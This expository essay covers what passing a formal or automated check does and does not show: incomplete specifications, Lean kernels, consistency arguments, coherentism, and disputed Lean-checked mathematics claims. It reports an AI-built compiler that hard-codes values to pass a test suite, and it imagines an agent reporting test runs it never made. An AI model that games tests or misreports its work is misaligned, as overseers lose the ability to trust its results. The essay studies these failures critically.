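# Self-consistent but wrong: what passing a check does and does not assure

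## What a check compares and what it leaves out

Verification means establishing that a result is right before anyone relies on it. Computers now do much of this work in mathematics and software. Somebody writes a *specification*, which states what the result must satisfy in a form that a computer can process. It may be a formal theorem, a contract attached to a piece of code, a suite of tests or a scoring rule. A *checker* is the program or procedure that compares the result with the specification. The *intent* is what the person who asked for the result wanted, whether or not it was written down. A result that passes the check meets its specification but may still be useless to that person, as even a task as simple as sorting a list can show.

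Suppose a program must sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order: for any two positions $i < j$ in the output, the number at $i$ is no larger than the number at $j$. A program that always returns the empty list, even when given [3, 1, 2], meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order. This is true for every input, so a computer will accept a proof, about one line long, that the program meets the specification. *Week 9*, a chapter of a course written in the programming language Lean, includes "the empty list is sorted" among its opening examples, and Lean proves it automatically.

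Teachers of verification have long used this mistake as a teaching example. Appel (2013) gave his students a sorting routine whose specification required only that the output be sorted. He had them rewrite it to fill the array with zeros, which counts as sorted, and then prove that it met the specification. A slide in the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* shows a program that overwrites the array with the numbers 1 to n.

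The repair is a second condition: the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same items occurring the same number of times. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the full definition. A function $f$ is a sorting algorithm if, for every list $l$,

$$\text{permutation}(f(l),\, l) \;\wedge\; \text{IsSorted}(f(l)).$$

Both halves are necessary, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation half. *Week 9* has the correct definition in its Lean code, but the English above the code gives the empty list as an example that would satisfy the permutation condition, which is false for any non-empty input. Lean accepted the file anyway because it checks the definitions and proofs and ignores the English.

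Incomplete specifications also occur outside the classroom. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research describes one that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and ruled out repeats. The empty list satisfies this specification because nothing requires a shared element to appear in the result. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", and only an automated test exposed the omission. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a more extreme, deliberate example, a machine-checked theorem about a routine that reorders one array to follow another. The theorem's condition on the output is "True", so it establishes that the routine returns some array without failing, for inputs up to a given length, but not which array. This is useful to know, and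 the paper states the limitation openly, but a manager who hears that "the sorting routine has a Lean proof" will probably think the routine has been proved to sort correctly.

### Four gaps

Between what a person wanted and what they end up using, there are four places where a pass and the intent can come apart.

*From intent to specification.* The empty-list program passes its check because the specification leaves out part of what the user wanted. Often the request itself is ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of "remove duplicates", which for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, giving [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, giving [1, 3, 4]. Either reading makes a good specification, but a correct proof for one is no use to someone who meant the other. Even the repaired definition of sorting, "sorted, and a permutation", can leave out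 something the user wants. Someone who sorts an alphabetical list of customers by town may expect the names within each town to stay alphabetical, which this definition does not guarantee.

A program's result can fail to match its specification. For example, a sorting routine with an off-by-one error might leave the last item where it was. Checkers exist to catch this ordinary kind of failure. A proof rules it out for every possible input, while a test rules it out only for the inputs tried.

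Checkers are themselves programs and have bugs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes a tool for testing the commercial programs that chip designers use to confirm that two versions of a design are equivalent. With it, he and his colleagues found several cases where these programs could "prove" something false, and the vendors have since fixed these bugs. He is not fully convinced that such bugs do much harm in practice.

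A proof about a program rests on assumptions about the inputs, the compiler and the machine, and these may not hold where people use the program. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes how Anthropic's model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, provided that the data is smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). It chose that limit, which no user had asked for, because it was enough to finish the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The limit is irrelevant for a web page but could matter a good deal for a database backup, and only someone who knows what the files are can tell whether it matters.

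A checker examines only the step from specification to result. De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs, holds for that step alone. The empty-list program games the specification, even though its proof also covers all inputs. De Moura also argues that proving exposes wrong assumptions, because they show up as steps that nobody can complete. This happens when a specification requires too much or something false, but it gives no protection when a specification requires too little, because a weak specification makes the proof easier. For example, a pair of programs that copy the data and copy it back would satisfy the zlib theorem, read as a specification for compression. Other evidence, including the tests that came with the original library, rules out such a pair.

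### What the different kinds of checker do

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Most AI work on mathematics uses Lean; Rocq and Isabelle are older systems of the same kind. The user first writes a statement in Lean's formal language. A person, an automatic search procedure or an AI model then produces a candidate proof. Lean translates the candidate into a plain internal language and passes it to the *kernel*, the small part of the system that decides whether each step follows. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put the main kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. The kernel is kept small so that a reader can audit it and need not trust the search that found the proof, even if that search was large or unreliable.

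Nearly everyone builds on a *library*, a stock of existing definitions and theorems. Lean's main library, Mathlib, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026, by Freer and Subramanian's count. The definitions deserve as much attention as the theorems because they determine what a statement means. A statement about derivatives in Lean, for example, means whatever Mathlib's definition of a derivative makes it mean, even at points where no derivative exists. Freer and Subramanian call the chance that a formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant "specification risk", and they say the kernel cannot detect it at all. In the Lean reference manual, Lean's developers also treat whether a theorem has a valid proof and what it means as separate questions.

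A *program verifier* does a similar job for code. *Getting Started with Dafny* (Koenig and Leino) introduces Dafny, a language in which the programmer attaches a contract to each routine. A *precondition* states what must be true of the input, and a *postcondition* states what must be true of the output. A routine that looks up a name by repeatedly halving a list might have the precondition that the list is in order and the postcondition that the position it returns holds the name. The programmer usually has to add hints, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Dafny turns the code and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does. Dafny also checks that other verified code meets the precondition when it calls the routine. It cannot check callers outside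 the verified code, so for them the precondition is one of the assumptions about the world.

AI systems increasingly produce the formal statement by translating ordinary mathematics or requirements into a formal language, which is called *autoformalization*. Lahiri uses the word only for translating complete texts, and calls the translation of loose requests "intent formalization". A translation is *faithful* if the formal statement means the same as the informal one. The proof assistant rejects a translation that breaks its grammar rules, but it cannot compare the formal statement with the English sentence, which it never processes.

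Looser checks have the same structure. A test suite is a specification made of example inputs and their expected outputs, and the checker runs the program on those inputs and compares the results. De Moura says that a C compiler Anthropic built with a team of AI agents "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite", which amounts to the empty-list trick applied to tests. When a language model acts as judge, the specification is a written rubric or instruction, and the checker is a model that may misread it, perhaps in the same way as the model that produced the answer. In a majority vote, several models answer the same question and the most common answer wins, so agreement almost entirely replaces the specification.

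A *consistency check* compares parts of a system's output, or the outputs of similar systems, without checking them against what they describe. A majority vote is a clear example. A proof can be one too. If a single AI system writes the specification, the program and the proof, the kernel is comparing three pieces of one system's work. Such a check lacks an *external anchor*, which is evidence whose errors do not come from the same source as the result, and which the producer of the result could not adjust.

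Anchors can take little effort to obtain. Someone who wanted a sorted list can type in 3, 1, 2 and look at the output. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, turns this into a procedure. It finds inputs on which several candidate programs disagree, proposes an output, and prompts the user, the one person who knows the intent, to say whether that output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. The effect is large, but the group was small and worked on benchmark problems.

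### Why the matter has grown

Until recently, a formal proof took so much work that the people producing it read the specification many times and could hardly avoid knowing what the proof was about. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, an operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expected AI to automate proving within a few years, and Donaldson dates a step change to the models of late 2025. Both conclude that the difficulty moves to the specification.

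AI systems also write much of the code. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic the share is 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Both figures come from AI developers describing their own code, and nobody has measured the share across the industry.

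People can approve code without reading it closely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom de Moura quotes, said "I don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff is the list of changes to a program), though he wrote a project he cared about by hand. People in companies evidently do still read code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after they adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Review has become the bottleneck, which gives firms a reason to replace it with a machine's check.

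How much this matters depends on who writes the specification. In what the speaker in *Provably Safe AI* calls "vericoding", a person writes it and an AI system supplies the program and the proof, so a person has stated the intent at least once. Kleppmann imagines AI helping with the specification too, and calls the danger of losing something in translation manageable. It probably is if somebody reads the resulting specification. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that when a team of Claude agents formalized the theorem in August 2026, they wrote and checked 29,511 theorems, and the only Lean that humans contributed was the one-line statement of the goal. One line is easy to read, but a payroll system has no one-line goal. If an AI system writes its specification along with the code and the proof, the person who wanted the payroll system may have read none of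 the three.

Someone told that a result passed a check can first ask what a pass would establish if the check worked perfectly. The next question is exactly which statement passed and, if an AI system translated it from ordinary language, how often such translations are wrong. The reader can then test whether the specification rejects wrong programs, and examine the checker and the assumptions behind the proof. If the evidence is a test score, the reader can compare it with the work it is meant to represent. If the evidence is agreement between models, the reader can find out how often those models make the same mistakes and whether anyone trained them to be consistent. The remaining doubts determine which external anchor to look for and how much evidence it must supply.

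## What consistency can establish when the check works perfectly

A consistency check can prove that there is an error, but passing it does not prove that any of the answers is right. If one program totals an invoice at 410 euros and another at 420, we know that at least one of them is wrong without adding up the invoice ourselves. If both give 410, they may both be right, or they may both have left out the same item.

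An inconsistency does not show where the mistake is. The logician Gottlob Frege had good reason to think his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell showed that they were not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* pairs this case with that of a historian who has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. Because she knows that historians make mistakes, she also believes that at least one claim in the book is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but some philosophers think she is justified in holding every one of them, and it would be odd for her to throw the book away. A contradiction in a system's output likewise gives a reason to look further, and often a hint about where to look. TiCoder, which asks the user questions when candidate programs disagree, uses such hints.

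Statements can also be consistent just because they have nothing to do with one another, as with "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday". False statements can be consistent too. The encyclopedia's example is "I am a coffee cup", which is consistent with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

Checking whether a large set of statements is consistent can be very hard. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a person who checks 138 beliefs with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. Even if each row took only as long as light needs to cross a proton, the whole table would take more than twenty billion years. Faster methods exist for many cases. But even a checker that detected every inconsistency would still pass some false results, and mathematicians can say quite precisely which ones.

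### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

*Peano arithmetic* (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It has rules for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. A theory is *consistent* if it never both proves and disproves the same statement. An inconsistent theory is useless, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

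Kurt Gödel found a way to give every statement and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Course notes from the University of Toronto write "PA is consistent" in this way:

$$\text{Con(PA)} \;=\; \neg\exists y\; B(y),$$

where $B(y)$ means that the number $y$ codes a proof in PA of the false statement $0 \neq 0$. In words, no number codes a proof of a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, implies that if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove Con(PA).

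If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent", even though the enlarged theory sounds absurd. If the enlarged theory led to a contradiction, PA by itself would disprove the new axiom. That would amount to proving Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem says a consistent PA cannot do.

The enlarged theory proves that some number codes a proof in PA of $0 \neq 0$, since this is its new axiom. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the statement is false. Yet for each particular number, the theory also proves that the number does not code such a proof, because anyone can check this by decoding the number. The theory is still consistent, so a perfect consistency checker would pass it.

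This theory also shows that what a system proves about its own consistency is not reliable evidence, since it is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Evidence that a theory is consistent therefore has to come from outside it. Gödel's theorem does not rule that out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a conclusive outside argument is possible for many theories.

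### Statements for which consistency is enough

Consistency guarantees truth for one class of statements, those of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". A mechanical test is a procedure that takes a whole number, always stops, and returns "pass" or "fail". One example is testing whether $n^2 + n$ is even.

PA proves the correct outcome of every finite computation, and so does Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory with only seven axioms. If any such theory is consistent and proves that every number passes a mechanical test, then every number does pass.

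Suppose the theory is consistent and proves that every number passes, but some number $k$ fails. Running the test on $k$ is a finite computation that ends in "fail", so the theory proves that $k$ fails. It also proves that $k$ passes, since it proves this of every number, which contradicts its consistency.

This argument doesn't require the axioms to be true. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent and proves the outcomes of finite computations, so whenever it proves that every number passes a mechanical test, the reader can believe that result.

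Some deep mathematics takes this form. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function of complex numbers is zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. It does not look like a statement about testing whole numbers one at a time. But Guy Robin showed in 1984 that it is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of every whole number from 5,041 upwards. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, turned this into a version with no undefined constants. Write $\sigma(n)$ for the sum of the divisors of $n$, and $H_n$ for $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every $n \geq 1$,

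$$\sigma(n) \;\le\; H_n + e^{H_n}\log H_n.$$

For $n = 12$ the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. If the inequality failed for some $n$, the left side would exceed the right by a definite amount, and a calculation to enough decimal places would show it. The statement "no $n$ shows a failure at any number of decimal places" therefore has the required form.

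Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Lean has checked the proof. Lean's axioms allow infinite collections far larger than anything in Lagarias's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis, and some people doubt that such collections exist. They can still accept the inequality if they grant that the axioms are consistent, but they must separately confirm that Lean checked the right statement.

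Testing numbers one by one would give much weaker support. Lagarias notes that even if the Riemann hypothesis were false, the exceptions to his inequality would be very sparse and all very large. A computer could test small numbers for a long time and find no exceptions, whether the hypothesis was true or false.

The guarantee does not extend to statements of the form "there exists a number that passes this test". If such a statement is false, a theory that proves the outcomes of computations will prove that 0 fails, that 1 fails, and so on. To contradict the statement, the theory would need to prove that every number fails, and it may be unable to, because a finite proof cannot use infinitely many separate computations. The theory with the false axiom is an example. A stronger property than consistency, called *1-consistency*, rules out such theories. A theory is 1-consistent if, roughly,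 it proves no false statement of this "there exists" form.

Someone can usually settle a claim that something exists by asking for an example and testing it. If a theory proves that some input crashes a program, the user can ask for that input and run the program on it. This exposes false claims that a consistency check can miss, because any example offered for them will fail the test.

### Eight functions that pass the same test

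Programs offer a case in which the wrong results that pass a check can be counted. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, studied how to test a program, and even correct its answers, by comparing its outputs with one another. Their best-known test applies to functions that take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. Two strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0 and no carrying, so 110 + 011 = 101. A function $f$ is *linear* if

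$$f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$$

for all strings $x$ and $y$. Every linear function adds up the bits in certain fixed positions and ignores the others. For instance, $x_1 + x_3$ is 1 if the first and third bits differ, and 0 if they are the same.

The test picks two strings $x$ and $y$ at random, runs the program on $x$, on $y$ and on $x + y$, and checks whether the equation holds. It then repeats this with new strings. The tester doesn't need to know any correct answers. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Lecture 16*, notes that three runs are the fewest that can work, because any pair of answers for two different strings that each contain a 1 fits some linear function.

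The theorem behind the test is that if the equation fails for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all pairs, then some linear function agrees with the program on at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of all inputs. For example, a program that satisfies the equation for 99% of pairs agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs.

For readers who want the proof, write $c_a$ for the share of inputs on which the program agrees with a linear function $a$, minus the share on which it disagrees. Replacing the bits 0 and 1 by the numbers 1 and −1 turns sums into products, and a standard calculation then gives two equations:

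$$\sum_a c_a^3 = 1 - 2\varepsilon, \qquad \sum_a c_a^2 = 1.$$

If $c$ is the largest of the $c_a$, each $c_a^3$ is at most $c \cdot c_a^2$, so the first sum is at most $c$. Therefore $c \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon$, so the program agrees with the corresponding linear function on at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs.

The theorem does not identify which linear function it is. Three bits give eight inputs and 256 functions, of which eight are linear: the constant 0, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 + x_3$, $x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. All eight pass the test every time. Suppose the user wants $x_1 + x_3$. The table compares it with another linear function, which also always passes, and with a program that computes $x_1 + x_3$ correctly except on input 100.

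| Input | Wanted: $x_1 + x_3$ | Rival: $x_1 + x_2$ | Program with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival gives the wrong answer on four of the eight inputs, so it is no more accurate than a coin toss. Any two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, whatever the length of the strings. Their difference is a linear function that equals 1 on the inputs where they disagree. It depends on at least one bit, and flipping that bit always changes its value, so it equals 1 on exactly half of the inputs.

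The program with the bug is wrong on only one input, yet it fails the test for 18 of the 64 possible pairs $(x, y)$, while the rival is wrong on four inputs and never fails. The test is good at detecting a stray error, but it cannot detect a wrong function whose outputs are all consistent with one another.

Three known values are enough to pick out the right function if the inputs are well chosen. If the user knows that the answer should be 1 for 100, 0 for 010 and 1 for 001, only $x_1 + x_3$ remains, because every other string is a sum of these three. Knowing that 000 gives 0 doesn't help, since all eight functions give 0 there. Knowing the answer for 110 doesn't help a user who already knows the answers for 100 and 010, because it is the sum of those two answers.

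With longer strings, the check saves a lot of work, but only for someone who already knows a few correct answers. A function on 20 bits has 1,048,576 inputs, and without a check someone would have to confirm each answer separately. If the function is linear, the correct answers for 20 well-chosen inputs determine all the others. With no known answers, 1,048,576 linear functions remain possible.

Reading these values from a program that has bugs requires some care. In the table, the program returns 0 for 100, where the function it nearly computes returns 1. A user who simply read off the program's answers for 100, 010 and 001 would get 0, 0 and 1, and would conclude that the program computes $x_3$. Course notes from MIT set out the remedy, called *self-correction*. To find the value at $x$, pick a random string $y$ and calculate

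$$f(y) + f(x + y).$$

For a linear function this always equals $f(x)$. Repeat it with fresh choices of $y$ and take the most common answer.

Self-correction works because $y$ and $x + y$ are each random, even though $x$ is not. If the program is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, each of the two runs is wrong with probability $\delta$, so the sum is wrong with probability at most $2\delta$. For the input 100 in the table, choosing $y = 010$ gives $f(010) + f(110) = 0 + 1 = 1$, which is correct. Of the eight choices of $y$, only 000 and 100 give the wrong value. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, each vote is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority of eleven independent votes is wrong less than once in ten million.

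As long as $\delta$ is below a quarter, a majority vote over enough trials gives the correct answer. The program can be this close to only one linear function, because any two linear functions differ on half of all inputs and the program cannot disagree with each of them on less than a quarter. But self-correction recovers that function whether or not it is the intended one. Applied to a slightly faulty version of $x_1 + x_2$, it would recover $x_1 + x_2$ just as reliably, so the user still has to compare the corrected values with three answers from a source other than the program.

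### Coherent systems of belief

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what justifies a person's beliefs. *Coherentism* is the view that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, without depending on a special class of foundational beliefs. Coherence requires beliefs to explain or support one another as well as be consistent. The three statements about Joan, arithmetic and Wednesday are consistent, but they don't explain or support one another.

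The *alternative-systems objection* is that many incompatible systems of belief could be equally coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that if coherence were sufficient for justification, all of these systems would be justified even though they contradict one another, so coherence could hardly be a sign of truth. Producing a rival system takes more than negating every belief in the original, since the negations may not support one another. Similarly, changing one value of a linear function makes it fail the test, while changing a suitable half of its values produces another function that passes perfectly. A stricter check leaves fewer wrong candidates, but the ones that remain may be very wrong.

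Some coherentists accept the consequence. Harvard University's *Lecture 17* (2025), a course handout on coherentism, gives their standard reply that two people with very different belief systems can each be justified, one in believing a statement and the other in denying it, because each relies on the rest of what they believe. This seems right about the two people, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to use a result, because the result may be wrong even if everyone who vouches for it is being reasonable.

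Laurence BonJour, who helped revive coherentism, tried to answer the objection in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. His Observation Requirement concerns beliefs that people have without inferring them from anything, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour called these beliefs "cognitively spontaneous", and he required a justified system to count a reasonable variety of them as likely to be true. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out the rest of the reply. Somebody must actually hold the system, and it must stay coherent over the long run as new observations come in. An invented system would presumably soon conflict with its holder's observations. BonJour concluded that two systems might meet these conditions, instead of indefinitely many, and he called what was left of the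 objection "very weak".

BonJour later gave up the view that coherence is sufficient, though he still expected it to be a major part of the correct theory. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (BonJour, 1997), he wrote that the objection "recurs all over again". A rival system can include the belief that spontaneous observations have occurred and have supported it. If the only test is whether this belief fits with the others, the rival passes. His earlier reply had relied on people being directly aware of which beliefs they hold and how these arise. A strict coherentist may not appeal to such awareness, because it is a source of justification other than coherence.

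The Harvard handout shows what was missing with the example of "Magic Feldman", who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs are coherent, so are Magic Feldman's, and coherentism would count him as justified in believing that he is in the middle of a basketball game, even though he sees and feels what a man at a desk would. One reply in the handout is to include experiences in the system along with beliefs, which makes Magic Feldman's system incoherent. This gives up the idea that only beliefs can support beliefs and lets in evidence from outside them.

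BonJour's mistake is easy to repeat with an AI system. Suppose an AI agent writes a program and reports that the program passed 200 tests. The report may agree perfectly with the program, its comments and its documentation, but an agent that had run no tests could have written the same thing. Rerunning the tests on a machine the agent does not control gives evidence that does not depend on the agent's report. Agreement among several models calls for the same caution, although agreement can be strong evidence when the sources make their errors independently.

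In each case, it helps to ask which wrong results would pass the same check. A consistent theory's proof that every number passes a mechanical test leaves none. The linearity test on three bits leaves seven, and agreement between two programs about an invoice leaves any total that a shared mistake could produce. A useful next step is to find a question whose answer would differ between the right result and the wrong ones, and to get the answer from an external anchor.

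## Finding out which statement was proved

"The proof is checked in Lean" is a claim about a formal statement, but most people who hear it have read only an English one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code, and readers had to work out what the code added. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, took this up on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He set out four questions that somebody has to answer before the claim shows that a theorem is true:

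1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the last three questions. For the first, somebody has to read the formal statement and understand the mathematics. Buzzard wrote that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet answered all four, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

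### Two statements that look right

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. If $n$ is at least 3, no three of them satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. Buzzard gives a short Lean version, which in ordinary notation reads

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

In Lean, $\mathbb{N}$ includes 0. Taking $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ gives $0 + 0 = 0$, so the formal statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because false statements are allowed, but it would reject any proof. Requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive fixes the statement.

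Someone trying to prove the faulty version would get stuck and soon see why. But an AI system asked to prove or disprove it could return a valid one-line disproof, and a careless reader might then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

The faulty Fermat statement claims too much. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used Goldbach's conjecture to build one that deliberately claims too little. He started from the version in which every even number $n \geq 6$ is the sum of two odd primes $p$ and $q$. For example, $20 = 7 + 13$.

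Karazoupis replaced the equation with the condition that $p + q$ minus $n$ is zero. In ordinary arithmetic this changes nothing. But subtraction on Lean's whole numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Writing this subtraction as $\dot{-}$, the altered condition is

$$(p + q) \mathbin{\dot{-}} n = \max(p + q - n,\, 0) = 0,$$

which holds whenever $p + q$ is no larger than $n$. The primes 3 and 3 therefore serve for every even number from 6 upwards, and the proof only has to name them.

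Six kernel checks correctly accepted this proof, because the altered statement is true. Running more kernels would not have helped, since each would have checked the same statement. Simple arithmetic reveals the problem, because the proof gives 3 and 3 as the two primes that add up to 20. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even targets this way, and the pair had the right sum only for 6.

The flaw in Karazoupis's work was easy to find. In a project with millions of lines, a single faulty condition could cause the same problem and take much longer to notice. Readers can check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, because proofs elsewhere in the code cannot change what the theorem means.

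### Code that proves less than the paper

Sometimes the formal statement is a valid theorem but not the one in the paper's title. Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard got the impression that the company released the collection while some formalizations were still incomplete.

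One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question from 1960 about the multiplicity of certain rings, with no restriction on their dimension or characteristic. Multiplicity is a number that measures how badly behaved a ring is. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement", but someone who cites the Lean code as proof of Lech's conjecture is mistaken. A specialist can usually find this out quickly by matching the last theorem in the code to a numbered result in the paper.

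OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because 55% of the papers had no Lean code, and three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

A reader may need a narrower result than a set of papers claims. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but a mathematician who wants to use the infinite family has to rely on the papers.

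### A dispute about a disproof

In August, OpenAI had released a smaller collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result came with Lean code. One result disproved a conjecture of the French mathematician Alain Connes. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group (a set of operations that can be combined and undone), and different groups often produce the same algebra. According to Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups with two properties, known as ICC and property (T). A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Property (T) is a condition on how the group can act that makes the group unusually rigid.

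To disprove the conjecture, someone must exhibit two groups and prove that both have the two properties, that the groups differ and that their algebras are the same. If a Lean file defined property (T) too loosely, a pair of groups could pass every check without being a counterexample.

In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, posted the abstract of a paper claiming that OpenAI's disproof is invalid. According to the abstract, tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code revealed two separate ways in which it fails. The abstract also says that formal versions of both objections compile in Lean without errors or gaps, and it concludes that the conjecture remains open.

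Both sides could now cite a proof checked by Lean. If both proofs are valid and Lean's logic is consistent, at least one side has drawn an English conclusion that its formal theorem does not support. The contradiction does not show which side is wrong, and running the kernel again would not either.

The conjecture is no longer open, because other mathematics has refuted it. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructed a different pair of groups and proved that they refute it. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, a few days before OpenAI announced its result. He also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T) and explains how to tell the basic pair apart: only one of them contains an element that must be applied four times to return to the identity. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper hosted on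 Anthropic's website, gives another explicit pair, built from whole-number vectors and matrices.

These results are not fully independent. Zhou found his construction mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and he notes that it uses the same general principle as OpenAI's. But he checked the argument himself, and another mathematician, Soham Chakraborty, read the manuscript closely. The conjecture is false regardless of what Nielsen found in OpenAI's code. Neither paper answers Nielsen's two objections, so anyone who wants to rely on the Lean file itself still has to read its definitions.

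### When the published problem is wrong

The English statement can also be flawed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left behind. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 and wrote the proof in Lean. The problem is to determine when every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers.

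The Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) preserves the discussion from the Lean community's forum. Buzzard wrote that before "everyone goes crazy", somebody who knew Erdős's problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct, and someone should check that the literature did not already contain a solution. He was suspicious partly because the proof was so short. James Hanson replied later that day that nothing in logic rules out a short proof of an interesting theorem, although he too guessed that someone had written this statement down wrong.

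By then Bloom had confirmed that the Lean proof was correct and that its statement matched a problem Erdős had published. But Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, and in two of them he left out a condition. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. It says that if an increasing sequence starts with 1, and no later term exceeds the sum of the terms before it by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms of the sequence. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is an example.

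Aristotle had solved the easier version. The harder one, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, seemed to remain unsolved. Bloom suspected that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it later, though he called this pure speculation. He noted one difficulty with this idea, which is that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument either. This suggests that Erdős and his colleagues may have overlooked it.

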